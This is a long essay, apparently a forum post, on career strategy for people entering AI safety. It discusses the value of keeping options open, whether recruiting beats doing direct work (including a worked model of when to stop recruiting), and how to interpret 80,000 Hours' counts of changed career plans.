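The best options may not have improved as quickly as forecast. *On GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life*, a later forum post, reported that GiveWell's published figure was $3,000 to $5,000 and had not changed since November 2020. A 50% improvement would have lowered it to between $2,000 and $3,300. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because GiveWell updates its underlying estimates more often than its published range. The broader prediction, that people would change their minds about which cause was best, has held up better. 80,000 Hours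 eventually made AI its main focus, and a reader with skills useful in several causes could have made the same switch.

80,000 Hours later put less emphasis on flexibility, for reasons that fit the formula quite well. It had become more confident about which problems mattered most, so it expected to gain less from further learning. It had also realised that more specialised jobs left people with good alternatives, so committing to one closed off fewer options than it had assumed.

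A case in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review illustrates the second reason. In 2017, it had advised some people to aim for technical AI safety research. Early the next year, key people in the field told it that such researchers should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. This meant that some of the people it had advised were following out-of-date recommendations. Most of them were studying machine learning, which is also good preparation for AI policy, engineering and well-paid jobs, so they still had other options even though they had chosen a specialised path.

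### Paying to keep doors open

People may also keep an option open because they hate to lose it, whether or not they expect to use it. Shin and Ariely (2004) tested this in *Keeping Doors Open* with a computer game. Players saw three doors and had 100 clicks. Clicking on a door took them into a room, where each click paid a small random amount, averaging 3 cents in all three rooms. Changing rooms used up a click and paid nothing, so the best strategy was to pick any room and stay there.

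For some of the 157 players in the first experiment, the doors stayed open throughout. For the others, each click shrank the doors they weren't using, and a door they ignored for 15 clicks disappeared permanently. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size. These players changed rooms 16.7 times on average and gave up 14% of their possible earnings, compared with 7.5 times and 8% for players whose doors stayed open.

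That could have been sensible, since players had to explore to find out what each room paid. In a second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks, Shin and Ariely therefore gave some players a practice round and told others that all the rooms paid the same on average. Neither kind of information significantly reduced the effect of the vanishing doors. In a third experiment, with 86 people, some players had to pay 3 cents each time they changed rooms. Players with vanishing doors switched more whether or not they had to pay. With paying and non-paying players combined, those with vanishing doors averaged 13.3 switches, compared with 5.4 for those with permanent doors.

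The fourth experiment, with 91 people, is the most useful for thinking about careers. The rooms now paid different amounts, and some players could bring a vanished door back at no charge. These players lost no flexibility when a door vanished, so they had no reason to prevent it. Yet they changed rooms 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for players whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely concluded that players were mainly trying to avoid the unpleasantness of losing an option.

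The players had only a few dollars at stake, and other researchers have since judged the game extremely demanding, so some of the switching may reflect confusion. People presumably think harder about their careers than about coloured doors. But Hanna can still apply the free-return condition to her own case. Suppose she sits an actuarial exam every six months to keep that career available. If she would feel uneasy about stopping even if her old employer let her resume the exams whenever she liked, then she isn't sitting them for the flexibility.

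Hanna may also overestimate how many options a job preserves. Shah, in *Optionality and Career Choice*, applies a statistical problem called the optimizer's curse to students who take prestigious general jobs. People who estimate the value of several choices imperfectly and pick the one they rate highest tend to pick one they have overrated. If ten jobs each kept five good options open, and Hanna's guesses were typically off by two, the job she ranked first would on average seem to keep about eight open.

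Shah's inference that people should do the high-impact work they already have in mind goes too far, because they can overrate that work in the same way. The more modest lesson is to distrust whichever estimate rests on less evidence. Hanna could find out where the last ten people who left her intended employer went, and count how many took a job she would want.

### Neel Nanda's year of internships

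Neel Nanda's move into AI safety is a good example of someone using an option. When he finished his mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, the standard ways to keep his options open were a master's degree and a job in quantitative finance. He had done finance internships at Jane Street and Jump Trading. The pandemic made the master's degree unappealing, and he nearly accepted a full-time offer from Jane Street.

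During his degree, he had spoken to an adviser at 80,000 Hours and concluded that he had been too perfectionist. He decided he should gather information about AI safety instead of trying to decide whether to do it for the rest of his life. After graduating, he did this through three internships. In his account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he describes the first, on theory at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as "kind of useless impact wise". The second, at DeepMind, didn't have much impact either, but he learned real skills and began to see the work as a possible career. The third, at a research centre in Berkeley, was "a bit of a mess", because he worked remotely with an eight-hour time difference and it wasn't a great fit.

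The year was close to a waste in terms of output, but it convinced him that the work mattered and that he had realistic job options. When Anthropic offered him a job on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, he took it. His case had all three parts of an option: he had a real alternative, he expected to learn something relevant to the choice, and he acted on what he learned.

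He might have learned as much from the DeepMind internship alone, but he couldn't know in advance which of the three internships would be informative. If each had a 40% chance of being so, doing all three would have given him a 78% chance of learning what he needed, compared with 40% for just one.

According to the 80,000 Hours profile of Nanda, he later thought he had taken the Anthropic job for the wrong reasons. He had given too little weight to having an excellent mentor and to his own excitement about the research. He had also worried too much about whether he wanted to do interpretability in the long term, when changing direction wasn't that hard. He left after a few months, worked independently for a while and joined DeepMind in 2022. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he gave similar advice about doctorates, saying people should treat them as a place to learn and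 leave early if something better comes along.

Nanda is an unusually successful researcher, so we can't tell from his story how often such a year works out well. He may also remember events as neater than they were. On his website, Nanda says he decided that finance wasn't for him, but according to the profile he enjoyed the internships a lot. Still, the choices that looked most flexible in 2020 were the finance job and the master's degree, and he wouldn't have learned much from either about whether he could do AI safety research.

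### When exploring is cheap

People who defend a slow start often reply that people give up very little by exploring early in their careers. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Alex Lawsen, who then managed its advisers, said that things that help later often conflict with doing the most good in this year's summer internship or the first two years after graduating.

The reply is right about most beginners. If Hanna would get only 0.3 units done in her first year at the think tank, she gives up 0.3 units instead of 1 by spending that year on placements. With the other numbers unchanged, the year of placements is then worth +0.3 even if she would switch only half the time. She would give up even less for a ten-week placement. But a year of placements still isn't worthwhile if she learns nothing from it, and a year is a lot for someone who may have only four. Placements also take up the time of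 supervisors, who are scarce in the field, and her own calculation doesn't include that.

The reply also gets weaker each time she uses it. In her first year out of university, she had little to lose by looking around. After three years and five conferences, she could be doing something useful instead, and she has already learned what was easy to find out. The version of the same Lawsen interview on 80,000 Hours' site also covers the downsides of constantly considering other career options.

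This affects the choice between the master's degree and three months spent checking published tests. Suppose the three months give her a 20% chance of learning that she should go into model testing, the degree gives her a 40% chance, and she would switch half the time. With four useful years, the three months are worth +0.5 and the degree −1.2. With twenty, the degree is worth more, at +5.2 against +3.7, if it does double her chance of finding out. But she could spend the three months first and still apply for the degree. If she starts with the degree, she may take two years to learn something she could have learned in three months.

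## Judging whether recruiting others beats doing the work

Hanna hopes that courses, placements or a degree will improve her own work, but her student group can reduce the risk only through what its members do. She could spend her evenings checking published tests instead of organising the group, so it is worth her time only if it leads its members to do more than she would have done herself.

### The multiplier argument

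*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives a simple argument for recruiting. A person can spend a little time on direct work, or use that time to get an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. The recruiter still has nearly all of her own career left, so together they contribute almost twice as much as she would alone. Matt Wage had made a similar argument for the wider effective altruism movement in 80,000 Hours' *The haste consideration*. He asked readers how long they would need to win over one person at least as effective as themselves. If two years would be enough, those two years could plausibly do more good than the rest of the reader's life.

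Bergal says the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how easily the recruiter can persuade equally talented people. Her evidence is mostly about the second. On the first, she says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, so she relies on her own judgement and that of people she trusts. In 2021 she divided her time between technical grants and recruitment grants, and she came to think the recruitment side was several times more valuable, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the opportunities to fund technical work are significantly better than they were then, though she still considers recruitment massively underrated.

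Her advice is for many of the people that organisations such as METR and Redwood Research are only just hiring. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her he didn't know how many of them could found or help lead a good recruiting organisation, but that those who could should strongly consider it.

Competition for jobs lowers the value of recruiting researchers as much as the value of becoming one. If Redwood's second choice for a job is nearly as good as its first, Redwood loses little when the first choice leaves to recruit people instead. But the people she recruits will apply for the same sort of job, and each of them will also displace someone nearly as good. If competition cuts the value of an extra researcher by 80%, it does so for both the recruiter and her recruits, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

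Recruiting beats doing the work only if the recruits do something that would otherwise go undone, or do it much better than the next person would. 80,000 Hours thinks this is common. Some jobs in the field draw hundreds of applicants, but it says few of them have what the employer wants, and the best candidate is often much better than the second best. It also considers it plausible that a share sale by Anthropic will bring a surge of donations, which would create more jobs to fill. The effect of an extra recruit therefore ranges from nearly nothing for a typical applicant to a whole career's work for someone who fills a post that would have stayed empty.

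### What 329 people named as their influences

Bergal's evidence that people can be persuaded comes mainly from two surveys her team ran, in 2020 and 2023. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included staff at AI companies and promising people early in their careers. In one section, they listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career path. In 2023, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

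| Influence | Share of the 329 respondents who listed it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |

Bergal notes several limits to the survey. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting. Respondents may have been thinking of programmes funded by Coefficient Giving, because it was asking the questions. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, so the 2% for MATS is weak evidence about the much larger programme that exists now.

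Two other problems matter more for Hanna. Everyone who answered the survey was already in the field or close to it, so although 82 of them named a university group, we can't tell whether those groups had reached 800 students or 80,000. The survey also can't give the number of recruits per year of organisers' time, which she needs.

An important influence may also have made only a small difference. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that the people she knew at Oxford perhaps led her to take AI safety seriously six months sooner, though this led to a summer fellowship. Her colleague Julian Hazell says a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster, but that he probably would have found his way into the work anyway. But Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research definitely wouldn't exist without MATS.

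All three could have named these programmes among their top four influences. But if a recruiter only brings someone into the field six months early, she adds half a year of work rather than a whole career. She would have to do this for two people a year just to replace the work she could have done herself. The survey strongly suggests that recruiting affects careers, but it doesn't show how much. Measuring that would require comparing the people these programmes reached with similar people they didn't reach.

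### The meta trap

The donor who funded the five-step chain of mentors and student chapters coined the term "meta trap" for several ways indirect work can fail. Steps in the chain can fail. Organisations can mainly reproduce themselves. Donors and recruiters can avoid deciding which direct work is best, and they may keep recruiting without ever starting the direct work.

Broken links are the easiest to put numbers on. For one of Hanna's members to reduce the risk, the group has to attract able students who weren't already committed, the student has to take a job in the field, and the job has to lead to a safeguard or a rule. If each of these happens half the time, given that the one before it did, the chance of all three is

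0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If Hanna already had such a job, only the last link would be uncertain, and her chance would be 50%. So her group would need at least four students for each person doing the work directly.

The chain may well have more than four links. With 24 students, each with an independent 12.5% chance of success, she should expect three successes, and the chance of none is about 4%. But the students share the first link. If the group either attracts the right people or doesn't, the average is still three, but about half the time there will be no successes. So a long chain can be a good bet, as the donor himself thought, and still be quite likely to achieve nothing.

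In a follow-up to his essay, someone who ran a local group worried more about mistakes that multiply. If Hanna believes each of the three links has a 70% chance of holding when the true chance is 50%, she will put the chance for the whole chain at 34%, nearly three times too high. The same optimism about the single link in direct work would make her estimate only 1.4 times too high. Recruiters also tend to be people who already believed in recruiting, which makes optimism more likely.

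Several organisations can also claim credit for the same recruit. Suppose five of them each spend $1,000 on recruiting Alice, who wouldn't have joined if any one of them hadn't, and she goes on to do an extra $2,000 worth of good. Each organisation can correctly say that it doubled its money, even though together they spent $5,000 to get $2,000 worth of good.

The two essays disagree about whether to worry about organisations that reproduce themselves. The first compares the danger to a club whose meetings are all about finding new members. The second argues that this isn't a concern, because nearly every chain of recruiters ends in some direct work, even if less than people hoped. In AI safety, the evidence seems to favour the second. Kairos, which supports student groups, runs a fellowship for their organisers, and 80,000 Hours regrets that most of the fellowship's participants so far have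 gone into research even though they would make good recruiters. That would be bad for Kairos if it wanted more organisers, but it means that recruiting is leading to direct work.

Failing to choose a cause is harder to notice in AI safety, because everyone involved has chosen the same broad problem. Hanna might recruit for "AI safety" without having a view on whether her members should test models, draft rules or explain the risk to the public. If the commenter who considers most current alignment work useless is right, and Hanna sends all her members into that work, she will achieve very little even if she recruits many people. Her recruits will be the ones doing the work, but she still can't leave the choice of work to them.

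### Whether there is too little recruiting or too much

A commenter on the first essay replied that people are generally biased against indirect work because the effects of direct work are easier to see and understand. He pointed out that most people once produced food, but most now work on improving how others produce things, and that this shift has accompanied progress. Critics have always complained that such jobs aren't real work.

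The history does show that a long chain of indirect work can be productive, but much of that work consists of designing tools that somebody uses, which is a step closer to the result than recruiting a person who might one day design one. The essay's author accepted that people in general are biased against indirect work, but thought that effective altruists have the opposite bias and were far more excited about indirect work than about the best direct charities. Both claims could be true, since people who join a movement and talk about it online are probably not typical.

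*Why we need more meta*, a reply to the same essay, argues that listing the dangers doesn't settle how much recruiting there should be. Everyone agrees that a movement shouldn't consist entirely of recruiters. We need to know whether the share of its resources now going to indirect work is above or below the best share. The reply estimated the current share at under 5% and guessed that 10–20% would be best. If so, a newcomer should put most of her effort into indirect work instead of dividing her time in the ideal proportions, because she can shift the movement's overall share only slightly and should shift it toward the best one.

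The estimate depended heavily on what counted as indirect work. A commenter compiling the organisations' budgets first found $4.2 million for indirect work against $52 million for direct charities. After reclassifying some organisations and adding more grants, he got $3.2 million against $62 million, or about 5%, with another $2.1 million that he couldn't classify. These figures also included research into which charities are best, which is quite different from running a student group.

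Nobody seems to have published a similar split for AI safety, but the shortage of organisers is visible in hiring. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI policy think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos and the research centre Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in other kinds of fellowship. An able organiser could probably do more good by helping to run the IAPS fellowship than by applying to it. The fellowships already have plenty of applicants and too few senior people to supervise them, so the shortage of organisers doesn't mean the field needs more introductory student groups.

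The history of MATS is a good argument against dismissing a project because it is indirect. Students at Stanford started it part-time. Shlegeris told Bergal that MATS and Redwood had been two different ways to get more technical safety research done, MATS by training people and Redwood by doing the research. He thinks it is very unclear which has worked better, but that MATS looks at least competitive. He says a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days would have been badly wrong. But he picked this example knowing how it had turned out.

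### When to stop recruiting

According to the essays on the meta trap, recruiting has to stop at some point, but they contain no rule for when. A simple model gives one, as an illustration, since nobody appears to have published this rule for AI safety. Biologists have derived a very similar one for insects.

Suppose that a year of Hanna's direct work is worth one unit. If she recruits instead, she adds *g* people a year who wouldn't otherwise have joined, each as productive as she is, and each becomes useful after *L* years. Someone who joins when *T* useful years remain will contribute *T* − *L* units. For each unit of direct work that Hanna gives up, she therefore gains *g* × (*T* − *L*) units, and recruiting wins only while

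*g* × (*T* − *L*) > 1, which means *T* > *L* + 1/*g*

The term 1/*g* is the time it takes to add one person. If that takes two years, so that *g* is 0.5, and people need one year to become useful, Hanna should stop recruiting when three years remain. Anyone who joins then will spend one year learning and two years working. A year of recruiting yields half of such a person, and therefore one unit of work, which is what Hanna would have done herself in that year.

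Her recruits could also recruit, which makes early recruiting more valuable than it is under the formula. This doesn't change when she should stop, because someone who joins with three years left has only two by the time he becomes useful, so he should go straight into direct work.

A colony of bumblebees or wasps that lives for one summer faces the same choice. It can produce workers, which make the colony grow, or males and new queens, which alone pass on its genes. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues, 2007) describes the classic result that the colony should produce only workers at first, then switch abruptly to males and queens. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* (Avila, Fromhage and Lehmann, 2019) gives the timing. If workers and reproductive insects die at the same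 rate, and either the queen or the workers fully control the decision, the switch should come when 1/*b* of the season is left, where *b* is the rate at which one worker adds offspring. This is Hanna's rule with no delay for training.

Hanna could lose most of the benefit of recruiting by continuing too long. Suppose she has six useful years, *g* is 0.5, *L* is 1, and all her recruits do direct work:

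| Years she recruits before switching | Total units from Hanna and her recruits |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| One | 7.25 |
| Three | 8.25 |
| Five | 7.25 |
| Six (she never switches) | 6.25 |

If she recruits indefinitely, she does barely better than if she had never recruited anyone. If her recruits also did nothing but recruit, no safety work would get done, however large the group became.

The model assumes that Hanna recruits at a steady rate, that her recruits are as good as she is and stay until the end, and that she could do either job. If recruits are half as productive, or half of them leave at once, *g* falls to 0.25 and she should stop recruiting with five years left. If she would produce only 0.3 units a year as a researcher, the second term becomes 0.3/*g*, and she can go on recruiting until 1.6 years remain. A researcher twice as good as anyone she could recruit should stop with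 five years left. This gives some support to a division of labour in which people who are much better at organising than at research keep organising for longer.

### Bergal's answer about short timelines

When a commenter asked whether short timelines favour direct work over recruiting, Bergal replied that they count somewhat against programmes for school pupils. She thinks recruiting most other people still looks very good even on very short timelines, because people often do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter added that some school pupils do too.

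Her reply is about *L*, and the threshold depends at least as much on *g*:

| Recruiting time needed to add one person | Threshold if recruits become useful in six months | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Two years | 2.5 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Ten years | 10.5 years | 11 years | 13 years |

Recruiting can make sense with less than two years to go if adding one person takes six months of someone's time, but if it takes ten years, quick training hardly helps. Bergal has seen the people who became useful quickly, but a funder is less likely to hear about those who took three years or gave up.

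BlueDot Impact's figures show how uncertain *g* is. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 people who took its courses now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of them 10% more likely to join the field, they produced the equivalent of about 100 careers since 2021. BlueDot has seven staff. Even if all seven had worked there for five years, their 35 years of work would give a *g* of about 2.9 and a threshold of about 1.3 years when *L* is 1. If the increase were 2%, the threshold would be about 2.8 years, and at 0.5% it would be 8 years. Nobody has measured this increase. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, the calculation also leaves out the time of the people who lead the course discussions. It also gives an average over all of BlueDot's work, and the next person it hires might add much less.

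Hanna's own figure is no more certain. If she and two other organisers have each spent a day a week on the group for three years, they have put in 1.8 years of full-time work. If one member now works in AI safety who otherwise wouldn't, *g* is about 0.56. Students also have to finish their degrees, so *L* might be two years, which puts the threshold at just under four years. But this estimate depends on one person, and if he would have joined the field anyway, *g* is zero and recruiting doesn't beat doing the work over any horizon.

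A participant in the forum discussion *Is the time crunch for AI safety movement building now?* asked whether people worried about short timelines should move from community building into direct work. By Hanna's rule, they should if they are sure that fewer than three years remain, but few people can be that sure. Someone with *g* at 0.5 and *L* at 1 might think two useful years and twenty are equally likely, and count a year in the short case five times as much as a year in the long one. For that person, time spent on direct work now is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3, and the same time spent recruiting is worth 0.5 × (5 × 1 + 19)/2 = 6. Direct work is worth more only if the chance of the short case is above about 77%.

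That result depends heavily on the recruits who stay for nineteen years. If they typically do eight useful years instead, recruiting is worth 3.25, compared with 3 for doing the work directly, and the inputs are too rough for that difference to show which is better.

Mitesser and colleagues found that an insect colony should stop growing earlier when the length of the season varies more from year to year. In their model, a family line's success multiplies across the years, so one summer without offspring ends the line. Hanna's calculation instead adds the cases together, so a large gain in the long case can make up for having nothing ready in the short one. Someone who thinks the field must have working safeguards in every case should stop recruiting earlier than her formula suggests, or at least make sure that enough other people are building them.

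### How long growth can go on

The strongest claims for recruiting assume that growth compounds. Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* restates Wage's argument as a rate of return *r*, with (1 + *r*)^*N* = 2, where *N* is the number of years it takes to recruit another person like yourself. If *N* is two, the return is 41% a year. That rate is possible for a young field. AI safety grew about thirtyfold between 2017 and 2025, or more than 50% a year, although 80,000 Hours attributes part of this to the general surge of interest in AI.

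But another twenty years at that rate would turn a thousand people into about five million. Long before then, recruiters would run out of people able and willing to do the work. If the field would reach about the same size anyway, starting to recruit two years early brings its growth forward by two years but doesn't double its final size. Reducing Suffering therefore calls the original argument too optimistic, but says early recruiting can still matter.

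*How valuable is movement growth?*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Project, similarly concludes that the effect on growth is a key consideration when choosing what to do in a young movement, while direct work is usually better in a relatively mature one. Sempere (2020), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, used economists' tools to model in more detail how a movement should allocate its resources, and plotted the results over periods of 100 to 10,000 years. Those periods suit a movement that expects to outlive its founders, but they are of little use to Hanna if she has four years, or even twenty.

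The working paper also found that direct work can attract people, because it shows that there is useful work to do and that the people doing it think it worthwhile. An academic can train dozens of students while doing research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood, told Bergal that people doing direct work should spend more time helping to bring in others, and that each kind of work makes the other more valuable.

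Doing both may suit Hanna better than choosing one. If she gets a job testing models, she could hand the group over to someone else and still give it five days a year, about 2% of her working time, for a talk each term and some conversations with members who want to do similar work. With four useful years left and recruits who need two years to finish their degrees, each person she adds will contribute two units. The five days are therefore worthwhile if they give her a little over a 1% chance each year of adding one person.

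## Reading counts of changed career plans

Hanna can only guess her chance of adding one person to the field each year. 80,000 Hours has tried to count the people whose careers it changes, and for most of its history it published its totals with long discussions of their flaws. Those discussions are useful for learning how to read such counts, including those that other groups publish with less explanation.

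### What counted as a change

A plan change is a recorded case of someone altering their career plans because of an organisation's advice or programme. *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (80,000 Hours, 2014) reports 107 significant plan changes. It estimates that over the next four years these people would do about five times as much work as had gone into 80,000 Hours, so the advice would make up for that effort if it made their work 20% more valuable. This assumes that all 107 changed their plans because of the advice. If half would have made the same change anyway, the advice would have to make the other half's work 40% more valuable.

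80,000 Hours at first counted a plan change as significant if someone's confidence in a career path, cause or next step had moved by at least 20%, the person credited the organisation, and there was a plausible story about how it had helped. *New definition of a significant plan change* replaced this rule in 2015. Staff had found a 20% shift hard to measure, and someone who went from 80% to 100% sure of the same career technically qualified. Under the new rule, people had to tell 80,000 Hours that it had caused them to change the path they intended to pursue, in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. The path itself had to change, as in a move from mathematics to economics, so feeling surer about a decision already made no longer counted.

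Two members of staff could now agree on whether to count a form, but they were counting what people believed about their own intentions. 80,000 Hours was clear about this. It treated its total impact as the number of changes multiplied by their average value. Every year or two, it estimated that value separately, asking whether the changes were improvements and whether they would have happened anyway. Between estimates, the count could rise for months while the average value fell.

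The survey also made it easy to say yes. *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (80,000 Hours, 2015) reports that the survey offered one respondent a $200 prize and asked whether engagement with 80,000 Hours had caused them to significantly change their career plans. Of 218 people, 85 said yes, and the organisation removed 13 it had already counted. Someone who had read the website, joined a student group and talked to a tutor in the same year would have had to work out which of these had changed their plans, and then answer only yes or no.

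### Ratings from 0.1 to 1,000

A simple count gives the same weight to a student who changes her degree course and a researcher who takes a leading job. 80,000 Hours therefore began to rate each change by its expected effect and add up the ratings, calling the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". For example, two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 would total 21 points. By the end of 2015, 453 changes had produced 606.6 points, according to 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016).

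The scale originally ran from 0.1 to 10, and the organisation added 100 and 1,000 in 2017:

| Rating | Typical case | Changes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Someone moves to gain better career capital, with no obvious focus on the most pressing problems | 1,618 by late 2017, after which it stopped tracking them |
| 1 | Someone pledges a tenth of their income to effective charities | 1,986 by late 2018 |
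| 10 | Someone starts graduate school aiming at AI safety | 133 by late 2018 |
| 100 | Someone becomes an AI strategy researcher at a leading organisation | 20 by late 2018 |
| 1,000 | Someone takes a similar position with about ten times the expected impact | 1 by late 2018 |

A person whose rating went up appears in more than one row. In its notes to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours also described negative ratings for people whose careers it thought it had made worse. It had recorded five such ratings and expected it had missed others.

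The 21 changes in the last two rows made up about half of all the points. By 2018 the organisation thought that a typical rated-100 change was worth closer to 150 points and a typical rated-1 change 0.7. With these weights, the same 21 changes made up about 70% of the total. The total therefore depended mostly on whether staff had judged a couple of dozen people correctly.

Most of these judgements were forecasts. 80,000 Hours gave a rating of 10 to people with roughly a 10% chance of succeeding in a rated-100 job, which is reasonable if the 10% estimate is right. But this meant it could award points years before any benefit. According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), only 40% of the rated-10 changes recorded in 2017 had started to have an impact. Another 30% involved people who were still building career capital, and the remaining 30% involved people who hadn't reached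 a first milestone, such as an offer from a graduate school.

When 80,000 Hours made an earlier attempt to convert the changes into money, the result depended heavily on such forecasts. In 2016 it identified 20 of the largest donors to charity among the people whose plans it had changed. It asked how much they had given since the change, how much they expected to give, and what share they credited to its advice. Fifteen replied. The organisation put its own costs at £1.5 million, including the value of what its staff could have done elsewhere. Counting only money already given, it had raised about 50p for each pound of cost. Adding what donors expected to give over the next three years increased this to £4.50, and adding their lifetime pledges increased it to £12.70.

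### How a total can move by itself

80,000 Hours aimed to triple its impact-adjusted total in 2017, but abandoned the target halfway through the year. According to figures it published that December, the total rose from 922 points in 2016 to 1,205 in 2017, well short of the roughly 2,770 needed to triple it.

80,000 Hours gave two main reasons for dropping the target. New readers took about two years to make a rated-10 change, so little of the staff's work that year could count toward the target in time. The staff had also come to believe that some rated-10 changes were worth about 100 times as much as a rated-1 change, so the points undervalued the work they most wanted to do. Suppose a month spent on popular articles produced 20 rated-1 changes and a month of individual advice produced one rated-10 change. The articles would earn twice as many points, but if the rated-10 change was worth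 100 rated-1 changes, the advice would do five times as much good.

The organisation then aimed for 40 rated-10 changes and recorded 50. It also redesigned the scale. Its points had roughly doubled since 2016 under the new version, but had risen by 31% under the old one. 80,000 Hours published both figures, admitted that it would have missed the original target, and listed that target among its mistakes. These disclosures make the redesign less suspicious than replacing a measure in a year when it looks bad would normally be.

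The total fell by 23% in 2018, mainly because 2017 had included the only career change rated 1,000. 80,000 Hours calculated that the total would have risen by 28% without that person. It had estimated a 25–50% chance of finding another in 2018, so the fall was weak evidence that the work had got worse.

Staff also became stricter without meaning to. In 2018 they recorded 38 plan changes rated 10, down from 50. They later decided that their standard had risen, making the count about 20% too low. Correcting for this gives 46 to 48, so most of the apparent fall came from the stricter standard.

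The counts also depended on how hard they looked for changes. In two months of 2017 they made a special effort to assess their impact, and recorded 11 changes rated 10 in one month and 13 in the other. They thought each figure would have been about seven without the extra effort. In 2018 they removed some survey appeals from the website, completed surveys fell from 6,680 to 3,909, and changes rated 1 fell by 23%.

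### Cotra's follow-up

The best news in the 2018 review was at the top of the scale, where 80,000 Hours (2019) recorded ten new rated-100 changes in one year, as many as in all previous years combined. It took this as encouraging, though "not strong", evidence that it had a repeatable way of producing them.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, then contacted some of the people behind the top changes and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave 80,000 Hours a significantly smaller role than the review had. 80,000 Hours re-examined its earlier claims and found that five changes it had rated 100 or more didn't meet its new standard. If all five were among the 21 it had recorded by the end of 2018, they made up almost a quarter of that total. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the recorded changes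 by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours wasn't sure how far to revise its figures, but thought its new standard was similar to hers. It called its credulity about causing career changes the most important mistake it found in 2019.

An example in the notes to the 2018 review shows why more detailed questions matter. Caleb was a policy adviser in the New Zealand government who already wanted to work on reducing existential risk. After advice from 80,000 Hours, he took a security studies degree at Georgetown University in Washington. He put his chance of being on that path without the advice at below 50%. Otherwise, he would probably have taken a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or stayed in his job, while still aiming at the same problem and open to moving abroad later. The advice may have helped him a lot, but he was interested in the problem before he received it.

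The size of the effect depends greatly on when people would have changed careers without the advice. In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours considered its first hundred rated-10 changes. Its core staff had spent 19 years of work on these and everything else the organization did. If each change redirected a 30-year career, the staff had produced 3,000 years of better work, or 158 times the time they put in. If each person would have made the same move two years later anyway, they had produced 200 years, or 11 times. Asking only whether the advice caused a change can't distinguish between these two cases.

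Even the two-year estimate may be too high. 80,000 Hours later said that it hadn't properly allowed for the career capital people would have gained in the meantime. Suppose someone moves into AI safety two years early and has 28 years of work left after those two. If staying in her old job for the two years would have made her 5% more productive throughout those 28 years, she has given up 1.4 years' worth of work, and the net gain is only 0.6 of a year.

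### Peak years and a 30% threshold

In 2019 the organisation used about a year of staff time to build two replacements. One measured the most valuable changes in "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years", where a peak year is a year of work at the most productive stage of someone's career. Staff estimated how many extra peak years the advice had caused, weighted them by how much good the work did, and discounted them because later help is worth less.

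For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an adviser's help gives the field three extra peak years from a researcher, about five years from now. Her work is half as valuable as the job used as a standard, and help loses 10% of its value each year. The result is

3 × 0.5 × 0.9⁵ = 0.89

This is closer to what a funder wants to know than a count of people, because it distinguishes a two-year head start from a new career. But the 0.5 depends on judging which work reduces the risk and by how much. Someone who thought most AI safety research was useless would put it near zero, and someone who thought the work sped up dangerous technology would make it negative. This was an outside evaluator's main concern about the measure.

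The second replacement, the criteria-based plan change, is simpler. It counts anyone who took a different job or graduate course if there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. It measures what people did, not what they intended, and staff can apply it fairly consistently. Its drawback is that someone who says 30% counts the same as someone who says 100%, while someone who says 25% doesn't count at all.

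In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported 188 criteria-based changes and a net gain of 11 top changes, having added 12 and removed one it no longer believed in. It also concluded that it had produced fewer changes in 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a bigger budget, yet 2018 had been the record year for rated-100 changes. Both can be true, because the rated-100 count dated each change by when staff recorded it. Staff took years to recognise the largest changes, so a record year on that count reflects advice given two or three years earlier.

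### The 2022 survey, one step at a time

The organisation's 2022 user survey narrowed a large number of satisfied people to a small number of impressive cases:

| Group | People | Share of the first group | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact | 1,021 | 100% | The respondents |
| Met the criteria for a plan change | 266 | 26% | Staff, from the respondents' answers |
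| Looked moderately impressive | 69 | 7% | Staff |
| Looked most impressive | 19 | 2% | Staff |

The figure of 1,021 shows that many people felt the advice had helped them do more good. They may have been right, but a person could give the same answer after only a change of mood. We also can't turn the figure into a success rate for the whole audience, because people who found the advice useless had little reason to open the survey. 80,000 Hours found something similar in 2019. People whose plans it had changed were much more likely to fill in its survey if they subscribed to its newsletter.

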